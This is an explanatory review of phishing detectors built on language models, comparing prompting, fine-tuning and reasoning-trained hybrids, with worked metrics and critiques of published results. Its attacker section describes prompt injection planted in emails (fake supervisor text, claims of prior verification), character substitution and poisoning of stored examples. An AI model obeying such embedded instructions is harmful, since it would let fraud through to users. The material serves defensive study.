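# Combining Prompting and Fine-Tuning in Phishing Detection, and How Well Language-Model Detectors Withstand Evasion

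## How language models classify phishing, and what an attacker can change

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker uses a message or web page to impersonate a trusted party, such as a bank, an employer or a delivery firm, and obtain credentials, money or access. A phishing detector labels an email, web address or web page as phishing or legitimate, ideally before the intended victim acts on it. In recent years researchers have built detectors on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They steer the model with written instructions (prompting), train it further on labelled examples (fine-tuning), or do both (a hybrid approach). Any of these detectors can score well on ordinary phishing and still fail when an attacker tries to evade it.

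The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, collects phishing reports from its members and the public. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) recorded 1,069,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2026, 10.1% more than in the first. The report counts each phishing site as one attack, regardless of how many links lead to it.

The share of phishing that involves AI is harder to establish. Of the 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), only 803, or about 0.4%, mentioned AI. But victims can report AI use only if they notice it, and a well-written email carries no reliable sign of whether a person or a model wrote it. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) examined emails instead of complaints. It estimated that, as of April 2025, language models generated at least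 51% of the spam in its dataset and 14% of the business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier to get money or information. Neither percentage measures AI use in phishing as a whole.

### What a detector receives and returns

The smallest input is a web address, which a detector can classify without visiting the page. For an email, the detector can read the text and the headers, which record the sender's address and the servers that passed the message along. For a web page, it can read the code, a screenshot, or both.

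Researchers choose how much of an email to give the model. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro with only the subject and body, then added the web address, sender and attachment details. They also asked for three labels (phishing, spam or valid), while most studies ask for two. ChatSpamDetector, which is built on GPT-4, includes both the body and the headers in the prompt, according to *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026).

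A fictional town library sends an email from cards@northfield-library.example with the subject "Your library card expires on Friday". The body reads, "Renew it at northfield-library.example/renew or at the front desk." The message is genuine, so the correct label is "legitimate".

The library's reminder is still not easy to classify. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of phishing written by language models, divides phishing text into a pretext, a requested action, a cue that presses the reader to comply, and a link or other means of acting. The reminder has all four: an expiring card, a request to renew, a deadline and a link. It is genuine if the library sent it and owns the site behind the link, but a model that receives only the subject and body has no direct evidence of either.

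The model must return its answer in a form that a mail server can use, which may be a label, a score, or a label with reasons. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, asked for exactly one of two labels, "Phishing Email" or "Safe Email". When a model wrote more, they extracted the label from its answer, and they left out answers from which they could extract none. A working mail server can't leave out those cases, because it must either deliver or hold every message.

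### One email, four set-ups

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through layers of numerical weights learned from a very large body of text. In *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025) distinguish two types of model. Encoder models such as BERT turn a text into a numerical representation suited to classification, while decoder models such as GPT and LLaMA write output one token at a time.

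The simplest way to use a decoder model is zero-shot prompting, which means giving it only an instruction. Hasan and colleagues' prompt assigns the model the role of an email security analyst, inserts the email and lists the two permitted labels. For the library reminder, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the reminder goes through if "Safe" is more probable than "Phishing". The model has not been trained specifically for this task, so anything that helps it tell phishing from ordinary mail comes from its general training.

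Now suppose the operator places six other correctly labelled emails above the reminder, including a real renewal notice and a fake one. This is called in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, and the examples influence the answer only because they are part of the text from which the model computes the next token. They can show where a particular organisation draws the line between a nuisance and a fraud, but they lengthen every prompt, which raises the cost of checking each email. Some systems choose new examples for each email by searching a store of labelled messages for similar ones.

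Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. In one common arrangement the developer fits a classification head, a small, newly initialised layer, in place of the part of the model that chooses the next token. The model turns the library reminder into a list of numbers, *h*, and the head turns that list into a probability of phishing:

p = σ(u·h + b)

Here *u* and *b* are the head's own weights, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights on batches of labelled emails to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A confident wrong answer therefore receives a much larger penalty than a hesitant one. If the reminder scores 0.08 and the operator has set the threshold at 0.5, the server delivers it. The operator can change the threshold later without retraining. The head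 needs no written instruction and outputs only the score.

The other arrangement keeps the model's ordinary text output and trains the model to write the label. Each training example is a prompt containing an email, followed by the word "phishing" or "legitimate", and training raises the probability of the correct word. When given the library reminder in the same prompt wording, the model writes "legitimate". Because this method uses both a prompt and task-specific training, it is a hybrid approach in the broad sense. The same method can also train the model to write reasons beside the label.

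Updating every weight in a model with billions of them takes a great deal of memory. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that works with either arrangement. For a weight matrix W with *d* rows and *k* columns, it substitutes

W' = W + BA

where B has *d* rows and *r* columns, A has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is a small number such as 8. W is frozen, so training never alters it. Only A and B change. In the usual recipe B starts at zero, so the model begins training exactly as it was. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096 it has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B at *r* = 8 have 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. The price is a restriction on what training can do: BA can shift the layer's output in at most *r* independent directions. A classification head falls outside this saving. It starts from random values, so the developer has to train it in full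 alongside A and B.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a detector has processed 1,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing.

| | Flagged as phishing | Passed as legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate emails | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of phishing emails that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged emails that really are phishing: 90 of 135, or about 67%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate emails that the detector wrongly flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

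F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 0.77 and drops sharply if either ingredient is poor. Accuracy, the share of all emails labelled correctly, is 94.5% in this example. A detector that flagged nothing at all would reach 90%, so accuracy flatters a detector wherever phishing is scarce. Precision also falls as phishing becomes rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate hold steady.

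Hasan and colleagues gave 200 emails, 20 of them phishing, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, all since superseded. The three models averaged an F1 of 0.793 with a bare instruction and 0.657 with a longer one that listed five warning signs. For Grok-3 under the longer instruction, the paper reports a precision of 0.343, a recall of 0.975 and an F1 of 0.460, but the F1 formula gives 0.51 for that precision and recall. A recall of 0.975 would also mean detecting 19.5 of the 20 phishing emails. When every F1 is recomputed from its precision and recall, the bare instruction still averages higher, at about 0.79 against 0.67. This is weak evidence that longer instructions do harm, because a single phishing email changes recall by five percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same with both instructions.

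The attack success rate is the usual measure for emails altered to get past a detector. It is the share of altered phishing emails that the detector labels legitimate. These test sets often contain no legitimate email, which makes precision uninformative because every email the detector flags is phishing. Hasan and colleagues report a precision of 1.00 for all three models in their tests of instructions planted in emails, where the test sets contained only phishing.

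### The attacker's position

An evasion attack changes a phishing item so that it gets past a detector but still works as fraud. Hasan and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only the email's text and does not use malicious attachments, hijack accounts or interfere with the network. They also assume that nothing outside the model verifies the sender. Mail systems commonly verify senders, so an email that fools the model in an experiment might not reach a real inbox.

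The attacker must also convince a human reader. A fraudster imitating the library could change almost every word of the reminder, but the recipient would still have to believe it came from the library, see a reason to act and reach the fake site. Many experiments check only the detector's label, not whether the altered message would still fool a reader. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes inserting chosen words into spam to mislead detectors based on GPT-2 and BERT, two small, early language models. When the words were placed at the start of the email, the detectors missed all of the spam. Positions further down are more practical for a spammer, according to the study, but the effect there was often weaker.

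Making a phishing email more convincing to its reader does not necessarily make it harder to get past a detector. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 participants, emails that a language model had tailored to each recipient had almost three times the click rate of generic phishing. This result is about people rather than filters, but a tailored email probably has less in common with the mass-mailed phishing in older training sets.

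Attackers differ in how much they learn from a failed attempt. Someone with an account at the victims' mail provider can send the message there first and see which folder it lands in. Someone with a copy of the detector can see how each edit changes the score. Others learn only whether victims respond. The adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack in response to it, is the hardest to plan for.

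An attacker can try many versions of a message with little effort. If each version had an independent 4% chance of passing the filter, the probability that at least one of 50 would pass is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. The true figure would be lower, because a filter that catches one version tends to catch similar ones. Hao and colleagues found evidence that attackers do use language models to generate multiple versions of the same message.

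Criminals also put signs of fraud where filters don't check. Fortra, a security company that contributes to the APWG report, saw a significant increase in scammers swapping the sender's display name with the subject line in the second quarter of 2026, presumably because filters search the display name for executives' names. It also noted more two-step phishing, in which the first email looks like an ordinary business inquiry and the link comes only after the victim replies. A detector that judges one email at a time has little evidence of phishing in that first message.

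### What the attacker can change

The most common method is to change the wording. The attacker can rephrase the message, reorder its paragraphs, pad it with innocent text or translate it, while keeping the request intact. This works when a detector relies on features that are common in phishing but not essential to it, such as irregular grammar or style, one of the five warning signs in the longer instruction from Hasan and colleagues. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers use AI mainly to remove typos and grammatical errors, not to change their strategies. Bad grammar is therefore becoming a weaker clue to phishing, while deadlines and links remain clues.

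An attacker can change characters in a message without visibly changing it. A Cyrillic "о" is almost impossible to tell from a Latin "o" on a screen, and some characters are invisible. The model, however, receives different character codes and may split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. Hasan and colleagues found five emails with odd characters in their data, and the models labelled them correctly in 42 of 45 predictions. The researchers acknowledge that those characters were left over from old email systems, so the result doesn't measure how well the models handle deliberate substitution.

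Prompt injection is text in the email that the model treats as an instruction. Hasan and colleagues wrote six kinds, including text written as if from a supervisor and statements that security systems have already verified the message. A prompted detector is vulnerable because it receives the operator's instruction and the attacker's email as one sequence of tokens and depends largely on its training to tell which is the instruction. A detector with a classification head always returns a score and has no written instruction for the attacker to override, but the added words can still shift the score.

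Tampering with training data or stored examples happens before the phishing email arrives and requires access that the attacker in Hasan and colleagues' experiments does not have. If a mail provider retrains its detector on messages that users mark as "not spam", an attacker could open accounts and mark fraudulent messages that way. If a prompted detector draws its examples from a store, a fake library notice filed there as legitimate could appear in the prompt when a similar fake arrives. An operator who uses an instruction alone has no stored examples to corrupt, but still depends on the text the model's developer collected for the original training.

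## Prompting compared with fine-tuning on phishing web addresses

Trad and Chehab (2024), in *Prompt Engineering or Fine-Tuning?*, made one of the first direct comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning for phishing detection, using web addresses alone. They prompted two large chat models, fine-tuned six much smaller language models, and scored all eight on the same 1,000 addresses. The best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted one by about 4.5 F1 points. Trad and Chehab called for research on hybrid approaches, which might combine the convenience of prompting with the performance of fine-tuning. They also called for research on how well such detectors resist attack.

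### Design and scores

The addresses came from *Web page phishing detection* (Hannousse and Yahiouche, 2021), a public dataset assembled in May 2020. Exactly half of its 11,430 addresses are phishing. *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection* (2020) describes how the dataset was built. The phishing addresses came from PhishTank and OpenPhish, which publish lists of phishing sites. For the legitimate half, Hannousse and Yahiouche crawled 12 addresses from each of 500 popular websites and added others that an earlier study had collected through the Yandex search engine. They removed duplicates and dead links, and kept at most 12 addresses from any one domain.

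Trad and Chehab set aside 1,000 addresses for the test, 500 of each kind. They used 9,387 of the rest for training and 1,043 to decide when to stop training.

The two chat models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 2, received the test addresses in 20 batches of 50. The first prompt contained only an instruction to label each address in a set format. The second added an instruction to act as a cybersecurity specialist analysing addresses for a company. The third kept that role and added a request for a short reason with each label, which is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out some reasoning as part of its answer.

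| Prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo, F1 | Claude 2, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 77.87% | 90.75% |
| With a role | 82.95% | 92.26% |
| With a role and reasons | 88.54% | 92.74% |

The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal for GPT-3.5-turbo and much less for Claude 2, which had less room to improve.

To fine-tune, Trad and Chehab added a classification head to each of six small models and trained all the weights for three to seven passes over the training addresses. GPT-2-medium, with 345 million weights, had the highest F1, at 97.29%. A 560-million-weight version of BLOOM had the lowest, at 92.43%, about the same as Claude 2's best score. Model size was a poor predictor of F1, since a version of LLaMA with only 58 million weights reached 96.62%.

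The published precision and recall imply that GPT-2-medium missed 16 of the 500 phishing addresses and wrongly flagged 11 of the 500 legitimate ones. Claude 2, with its best prompt, missed 46 and wrongly flagged 25. That difference is too large to attribute to chance in a test of this size.

The fine-tuned model has only a small lead over older methods. Trad and Chehab list an earlier study that reached 97.01% on the same dataset with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is not a language model. GPT-2-medium's advantage of 0.28 points amounts to about three addresses in 1,000. The experiment supports training on labelled addresses, but it gives little reason to train a language model rather than another kind of model.

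### What each side had to work with

The fine-tuned models were trained on 9,387 labelled addresses, while the prompted models were given none, so the experiment compared different amounts of information as well as different methods. Trad and Chehab also used different models for prompting and fine-tuning, so their scores can't show how much Claude 2 would have improved with training.

Batches of 50 may have put the chat models at a further disadvantage, because a model that writes 50 labels in one answer can assign labels to the wrong addresses or let one judgement influence the next. *Benchmarking 21 Open-Source Large Language Models for Phishing Link Detection* (Nasution, Monika and colleagues, 2025) used the same 1,000 test addresses but submitted them one at a time, and one of its four prompts included four labelled examples. The best result was an F1 of 91.24%, from Llama 3.3 with 70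 billion weights and the four examples. Without examples, the same model scored 88.81%. These models therefore still scored below GPT-2-medium, even with single addresses and a few examples. The study did not rerun Claude 2, which might have gained more.

Their results also contradict Trad and Chehab on reasoning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the average F1 of the 21 models from about 82% to about 59%, and Llama 3.3 took 33 times as long. Nasution and colleagues suggest that models which reasoned at length became overcautious and labelled nearly everything as phishing, but this can't fully explain the drop. On a balanced test, a detector that flags every address has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%, yet 13 of the 21 models scored lower. Those 13 must have missed phishing addresses or written answers from which the researchers' software failed to extract the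 label, a possibility that Nasution and colleagues raise.

The way the dataset was split gave the fine-tuned models another advantage. The dataset holds up to 12 addresses from a single domain, so a random split will put addresses from the same domain in both the training and test sets. A model can then score well by memorizing domains, which would not help it detect a phishing site on a newly registered domain.

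Training a detector on one collection of addresses and testing it on another shows more fairly what it has learned. *LLMs are One-Shot URL Classifiers and Explainers* (Rashid, Ranaweera and colleagues, 2024) reports such scores for URLTran, an encoder model fine-tuned on web addresses. When trained on any one of three datasets, URLTran had an F1 of 0.99 on held-out addresses from that dataset, but 0.67 to 0.93 on the other two. The lowest score is no better than flagging every address as phishing. Part of the drop may come from the classification head, which can be brittle when the data change.

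Rashid and colleagues then gave GPT-4 Turbo a prompt with one labelled example, a Google Scholar address, and asked for about 40 words of reasoning followed by a label. It scored 0.87, 0.95 and 0.94 on the three datasets. Each score was below that of the URLTran model trained on the same dataset and above those of the two URLTran models trained on the other datasets. Fine-tuning's lead in Trad and Chehab's experiment thus applies to addresses like those the model was trained on. An organisation that fine-tunes on plenty of recent labelled addresses from its own traffic can expect to keep some of that lead, while one that uses a public dataset from 2020 may not.

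Trad and Chehab did not test either kind of detector against attacks. *MalURLBench* (2026) has since tested 12 popular language models, prompted rather than fine-tuned, on 61,845 malicious addresses disguised by changes to their subdomains, paths or parameters, and found a high attack success rate.

### When phishing is rare

Half of the test addresses were phishing, a far higher share than in real use. Trad and Chehab therefore retested their two best detectors on sets with less phishing. When 5% of the addresses were phishing, F1 fell to 76.19% for GPT-2-medium and 59.15% for Claude 2.

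Neither detector had become worse at judging an address. The fall comes from how F1 combines the errors. It can be written directly in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

Removing most of the phishing addresses reduces the number caught, but the legitimate addresses still produce false alarms. If the retest used 500 addresses, 25 of them phishing, the counts below reproduce both published scores to two decimal places.

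| | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium, 50% phishing | 484 | 16 | 11 | 97.8% | 97.29% |
| GPT-2-medium, 5% phishing | 24 | 1 | 14 | 63% | 76.19% |
| Claude 2, 50% phishing | 454 | 46 | 25 | 94.8% | 92.74% |
| Claude 2, 5% phishing | 21 | 4 | 25 | 46% | 59.15% |

Claude 2 raised 25 false alarms in each test, compared with 454 correct detections in the first and fewer than 25 in the second.

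The same reasoning gives the precision at any share of phishing. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and phishing share *s*,

precision = r × s / (r × s + f × (1 − s))

GPT-2-medium's false positive rate was 2.2% (11 in 500) on the balanced test and about 2.9% on the 5% test, based on that test's counts. Suppose the rate is 2.5%, between the two, and the detector receives 10,000 addresses, 1% of them phishing. At a recall of 96.8%, it would catch about 97 of the 100 phishing addresses and flag about 248 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Only 97 of its 345 alarms would be real, so its precision would be about 28%, despite an F1 above 97% on the balanced test. Precision would be about 31% at a false positive rate of 2.2% and about 25% at 2.9%.

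An operator can improve precision by raising the threshold on the classification head's score. Trad and Chehab report that GPT-2-medium still caught 91.2% of phishing when they held the false positive rate to 1%. If 1% of addresses were phishing, that setting would bring precision to about 48%, but it would let through nearly three times as much phishing as the lower threshold. Reaching 90% precision without losing recall would take a false positive rate of about 0.1%. A test with 500 legitimate addresses is too small to measure that rate, because it would produce only about 0.5 false alarms on average.

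How rare phishing is depends on where the detector sits and what other filters have already removed. Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud (2026), in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification*, put it at roughly 1% of inbound traffic but also assume about 5% for real inboxes. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, built test sets with phishing shares from 0.05% to 5%, alongside a full set with 24%. Their detectors read the web page's code as well as its address, and all the test pages were newer than the training pages. They compared a fine-tuned encoder with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they prompted without examples. The table gives the precision of each when set to catch 90% of phishing.

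| Share of phishing | Fine-tuned encoder | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 97% | 94% |
| 5% | 86% | 79% |
| 1% | 54% | 41% |
| 0.05% | 9% | 4% |

The two detectors perform almost equally in the first row. In the third row, the prompted model raises about 130 false alarms for every 90 phishing pages it catches, compared with about 76 for the encoder. Dalton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the encoder's training on their data. The fine-tuned model had the same advantage in Trad and Chehab's experiment. Both experiments suggest that balanced tests understate the value of fine-tuning to an operator, at least when the training data resemble the traffic.

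### Later models and longer prompts

Chat models have improved since Claude 2. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3-Beta on 10,000 addresses, half of them phishing. Each model ran first with only an instruction and then with six labelled examples, three phishing and three legitimate.

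| Model | F1, no examples | F1, six examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.881 | 0.907 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.876 | 0.927 |
| Grok-3-Beta | 0.900 | 0.940 |

Examples in the prompt helped all three models on this test. With them, Grok-3-Beta missed 248 phishing addresses instead of 950, but it flagged about 346 legitimate addresses instead of 132, based on the published recall for legitimate addresses. On balanced data, that is a net improvement. If 1% of addresses were phishing, the formula above gives a precision of about 24% without the examples and 12% with them, so the prompt with examples would have a larger share of false alarms despite its better F1 on this test.

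Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested the models with rare phishing and describe their performance as robust. However, their tables average each measure over the two classes, which hides low precision on phishing. When phishing is rare, nearly every address that a model labels legitimate is legitimate, so precision on that class is always close to 1 and raises the average. Separating the classes gives a precision on phishing of between 7% and 28% at a 1% phishing share, depending on the model and the sample. In one sample, Grok-3-Beta flagged about 44 addresses, of which nine were phishing. These figures are rough because each sample contained only ten phishing addresses, but they agree well with the arithmetic.

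At a 10% share, more examples did not reliably help. Grok-3-Beta's averaged F1 was 0.854 with no examples, 0.906 with one, 0.821 with three and 0.831 with nine. GPT-4o did worse with one example than with none and best with nine. An operator would have to test how many examples to use, and probably which ones, for each model.

The benchmark includes no fine-tuned detector, so it doesn't measure how far prompting still trails fine-tuning. Its addresses came from *PhiUSIIL Phishing URL (Website)* (Prasad and Chandra, 2024), a dataset of 235,795 addresses. Ismail and colleagues trained a decision-tree classifier on a mixture of that dataset and a smaller one and reached an F1 of 99.84%, with 20 false alarms among 20,295 legitimate test addresses. They warn against taking such scores at face value, because most of their training addresses began with "www" and a model trained on such data can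 classify plain google.com as phishing. Partly for this reason, their system checks a list of 10,000 popular domains before running the classifier. A prompted model is unlikely to make that mistake, because its general training data included google.com many times.

A comparison that does include a fine-tuned detector is Trikilis and Rashid (2026), in *Eliciting Least-to-Most Reasoning for Phishing URL Detection*. Least-to-most prompting breaks a problem into smaller questions that the model answers in turn, and each answer becomes part of the material for the next. Trikilis and Rashid adapted it to web addresses by adding a running score:

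1. The prompt contains the address and asks the model to pose one sub-question, such as whether the domain imitates a known brand.
2. The model answers its own question in 80 to 100 words and estimates, as a percentage, how likely the address is to be phishing.
3. A program compares the estimate with two thresholds that the operator has chosen. At or above the upper one, the address counts as phishing. At or below the lower one, it counts as legitimate.
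4. If the estimate lies between the thresholds, the model receives its earlier answers and poses another sub-question.
5. After ten rounds without a decision, the program labels the address as phishing.

In one example, the model first examined the domain, found an ordinary Australian business name and estimated a 35% chance of phishing. It then examined the folders and file name after the domain, which looked like something an intruder had placed on a hacked website, and raised its estimate to 90%. A prompt that requires an immediate verdict gives the model less opportunity to revise its first impression.

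Trikilis and Rashid tested four models on 1,000 addresses from each of the three datasets that Rashid and colleagues used. Average F1 across all models and datasets was 0.904 with least-to-most prompting and 0.873 with the earlier one-example prompt. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, improved the most on two of the datasets. GPT-4.1's score barely changed on one dataset and fell slightly on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average F1, at 0.962.

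The extra rounds corrected some errors and introduced others. On one dataset, GPT-4.1 needed an unusually long run of questions to classify 24 addresses correctly, and the one-example prompt had got 19 of those wrong. But over all 1,000 addresses in that dataset, least-to-most prompting was right on just seven more than the one-example prompt, 944 compared with 937. Each extra round also requires another call to the model, which matters to a mail provider checking millions of links. Having several prompted models vote on each address also takes extra calls.

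URLTran, fine-tuned on each dataset, scored 0.99 on all of them. No prompted model reached 0.99 on any dataset. The best one came within about 0.03, a smaller gap than the 0.045 between Claude 2 and GPT-2-medium, though on different addresses. The least-to-most study's results therefore contradict its abstract, which states that the method "consistently outperforms both one-shot and supervised approaches".

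Better prompting seems to account for more of that progress than better models do. With the one-example prompt, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.92 across the three datasets in 2024. In the later study, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.94 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.92 with the same kind of prompt. Newer models have since overtaken both and could score higher on these datasets. Trikilis and Rashid compared their method with URLTran only on datasets that had supplied URLTran's training data. They did not repeat the comparison on datasets new to URLTran, where GPT-4 Turbo had already beaten it with a single example.

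## Training detectors to give reasons before a verdict

Prompting for reasons requires a capable model to reason through every email. A hybrid approach is to collect reasoned answers once and fine-tune a smaller model to write similar ones. In *Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models*, Lin, Liu and Fan (2025) found that this approach made three small models far more accurate than training on labels alone. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) tried it on three larger models, and all three became less accurate.

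The method changes the penalty that training reduces. Let *x* be the prompt with the email in it, *y* the correct verdict, and *r* a reason made up of *n* tokens. Training on labels alone reduces

−log p(y | x)

while training on a reason followed by a verdict reduces

−Σ log p(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − log p(y | x, r)

If the reason is 60 tokens long, 60 terms of this sum concern the reason and only the last concerns the verdict. After training, the model generates its own reason, then a verdict that depends on it. For the library's reminder, it might write that the email asks for no password and offers the front desk as an alternative, which makes "legitimate" the likelier next word. A mistaken reason can just as easily make the wrong verdict likelier.

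### Explanations for 1,000 emails

Lin and colleagues wanted detectors that could run on a single consumer graphics card, so they chose LLaMA-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which have between 1.5 and 3.8 billion weights. When a prompt asked for a one-word label, the models often failed to follow the format and tended to give the same label regardless of the email. They therefore asked the models for their reasoning first, then a verdict between special symbols so that a program could find it.

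That prompt alone was not enough. Phi-4-mini did best on SpamAssassin, an old public collection of emails, with an accuracy of 0.647. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 30% of the test emails were spam, so a detector that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of about 0.70.

They then gave GPT-4o-mini 1,000 training emails with their correct labels and asked it to explain why each was or was not phishing. Using LoRA, they trained each small model to write the explanation and then the label. They did this separately for SpamAssassin and for another old collection, CEAS_08. GPT-4o-mini saw the labels, so it only had to justify them. When it classified CEAS_08 emails itself, its accuracy was 0.854, below the 0.917 that Phi-4-mini reached after training.

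For comparison, Lin and colleagues also trained the small models on labels without explanations. The table gives accuracy on test emails from the same collection as the training emails.

| Model and collection | Prompted only | Trained on labels | Trained with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, SpamAssassin | 0.587 | 0.571 | 0.963 |
| Phi-4-mini, SpamAssassin | 0.647 | 0.822 | 0.968 |
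| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, SpamAssassin | 0.388 | 0.547 | 0.860 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, CEAS_08 | 0.671 | 0.346 | 0.891 |
| Phi-4-mini, CEAS_08 | 0.808 | 0.814 | 0.917 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, CEAS_08 | 0.657 | 0.573 | 0.860 |

Explanations cut Phi-4-mini's errors on SpamAssassin from about 190 to about 34 in 1,069 emails. A support vector machine (SVM), a much older kind of classifier, made about 35 errors using a numerical summary of each email from a small encoder. On CEAS_08, XGBoost used the same kind of summary and had an accuracy of 0.997, or three errors per 1,000 emails, compared with 83 for Phi-4-mini. The small language models do produce reasons that a person can read, but Lin and colleagues did not assess whether they were correct.

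They also combined the trained models in two ways. In a majority vote, all three models judged the email. In the other method, LLaMA and Phi-4-mini each gave an answer, and the answer with the higher confidence won. Confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model had assigned to the N tokens of its output:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

If the output includes the explanation, doubt about the verdict barely changes this mean. With 60 tokens, a drop in the verdict's probability from 0.99 to 0.55 lowers the mean by about 1%, so the method largely selects the model with the more predictable prose. The vote reached 0.976 on SpamAssassin and the confidence method 0.975, about eight fewer errors than Phi-4-mini alone. On CEAS_08 both did worse than Phi-4-mini alone, at 0.884 and 0.895.

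### A suspicious baseline

The benefit of explanations depends on what the models could have learned from labels alone. LLaMA's label-only results are too poor to be a fair measure of that, because a model that had learned nothing from its 1,000 labels should have done better. On CEAS_08, reversing all its verdicts would have raised its accuracy from 0.346 to 0.654. On SpamAssassin, only 22% of the emails it flagged were spam, a lower share than in the test set as a whole.

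Lin and colleagues argue that a one-word target doesn't suit a model built to write open-ended text. But Phi-4-mini gained 17.5 points on SpamAssassin from such targets, so they did not fail with every model. A fault in training or scoring could also explain LLaMA's results. For example, Lin and colleagues don't specify which prompt they used to test the label-only models. If they used the one that asks for reasoning first, the models had been trained to skip that step.

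The CEAS_08 figures give another reason for doubt. The share of test emails that were phishing can be calculated from precision, recall and accuracy. It comes to 41% to 47% for the label-only results and 54% to 57% for the results with explanations, although all the models should have been tested on the same 1,000 emails. Such a mismatch could arise if answers without a readable verdict were counted in some measures but not in others. Phi-4-mini's gain on SpamAssassin is more credible than LLaMA's, but it came from the same procedure.

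### Emails from other collections

The case for the small language models is stronger on unfamiliar mail. Lin and colleagues tested the detectors trained on one collection on other collections, including Enron (corporate email) and Ling (a mailing list for linguists).

| Trained on SpamAssassin | Accuracy on Ling | Accuracy on Enron |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini with explanations | 0.972 | 0.908 |
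| LLaMA-3.2-3B with explanations | 0.978 | 0.878 |
| SVM | 0.938 | 0.716 |
| XGBoost | 0.924 | 0.644 |

XGBoost also did worse outside its training collection. Trained on CEAS_08, it scored 0.997 on that collection but 0.836 on Ling, where its F1 was below 0.5. Phi-4-mini and LLaMA, also trained on CEAS_08, stayed above 0.85 in accuracy and 0.8 in F1 on all four collections. Toth and colleagues cite a similar failure, in which classical models trained on old collections lost up to 40 points of accuracy on emails written by language models.

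Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The small models handled it better than the classical ones, but the published transfer results don't show whether explanations were the reason, because they include no language model trained on labels alone. Pretraining on a vast amount of general text may have helped Phi-4-mini and LLaMA on Enron.

All these scores measure spam detection more than phishing detection. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), which presents a new set of synthetic company emails, describes SpamAssassin as designed for general spam filtering. Ismail and colleagues corrected the labels in a merged dataset of CEAS, Enron, SpamAssassin and Ling emails because the positive label in each of those collections means spam. In those collections, an advertisement for cheap software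 counts as a positive example even though it impersonates nobody.

### Three larger models, one corpus or three

Bobe and colleagues, at a US Navy research centre, studied domain shift. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, Gemma 2 with 9 billion and a Mistral model with 12 billion. To save memory, they stored the original weights in 4-bit form and trained LoRA adapters.

Each model had two versions. The "specialist" trained only on about 33,700 Enron emails from the early 2000s. The "generalist" also trained on about 6,600 SpamAssassin emails and 18,600 from a newer phishing corpus. Bobe and colleagues describe the newer corpus as containing only phishing, but it must also contain legitimate emails, because the untrained Llama's precision on it was 0.53, and precision would be 1 if every email were phishing.

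| Model | Specialist's F1 on Enron | Generalist's F1 on the mixed test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.665 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.597 | 0.913 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.809 | 0.838 |

Bobe and colleagues conclude from the first row that Llama can't integrate diverse data. But its two scores come from different test sets, and the mixed one may be harder for it. To show that diverse training did harm, they would need both versions' scores on the same emails, which the published tables don't include. On the mixed test set, Llama's F1 was 0.588 before training, so training on the three corpora improved it, though much less than it improved Gemma, which started at 0.502. The results therefore support the weaker claim that Llama gained less from this training than the other two models did.

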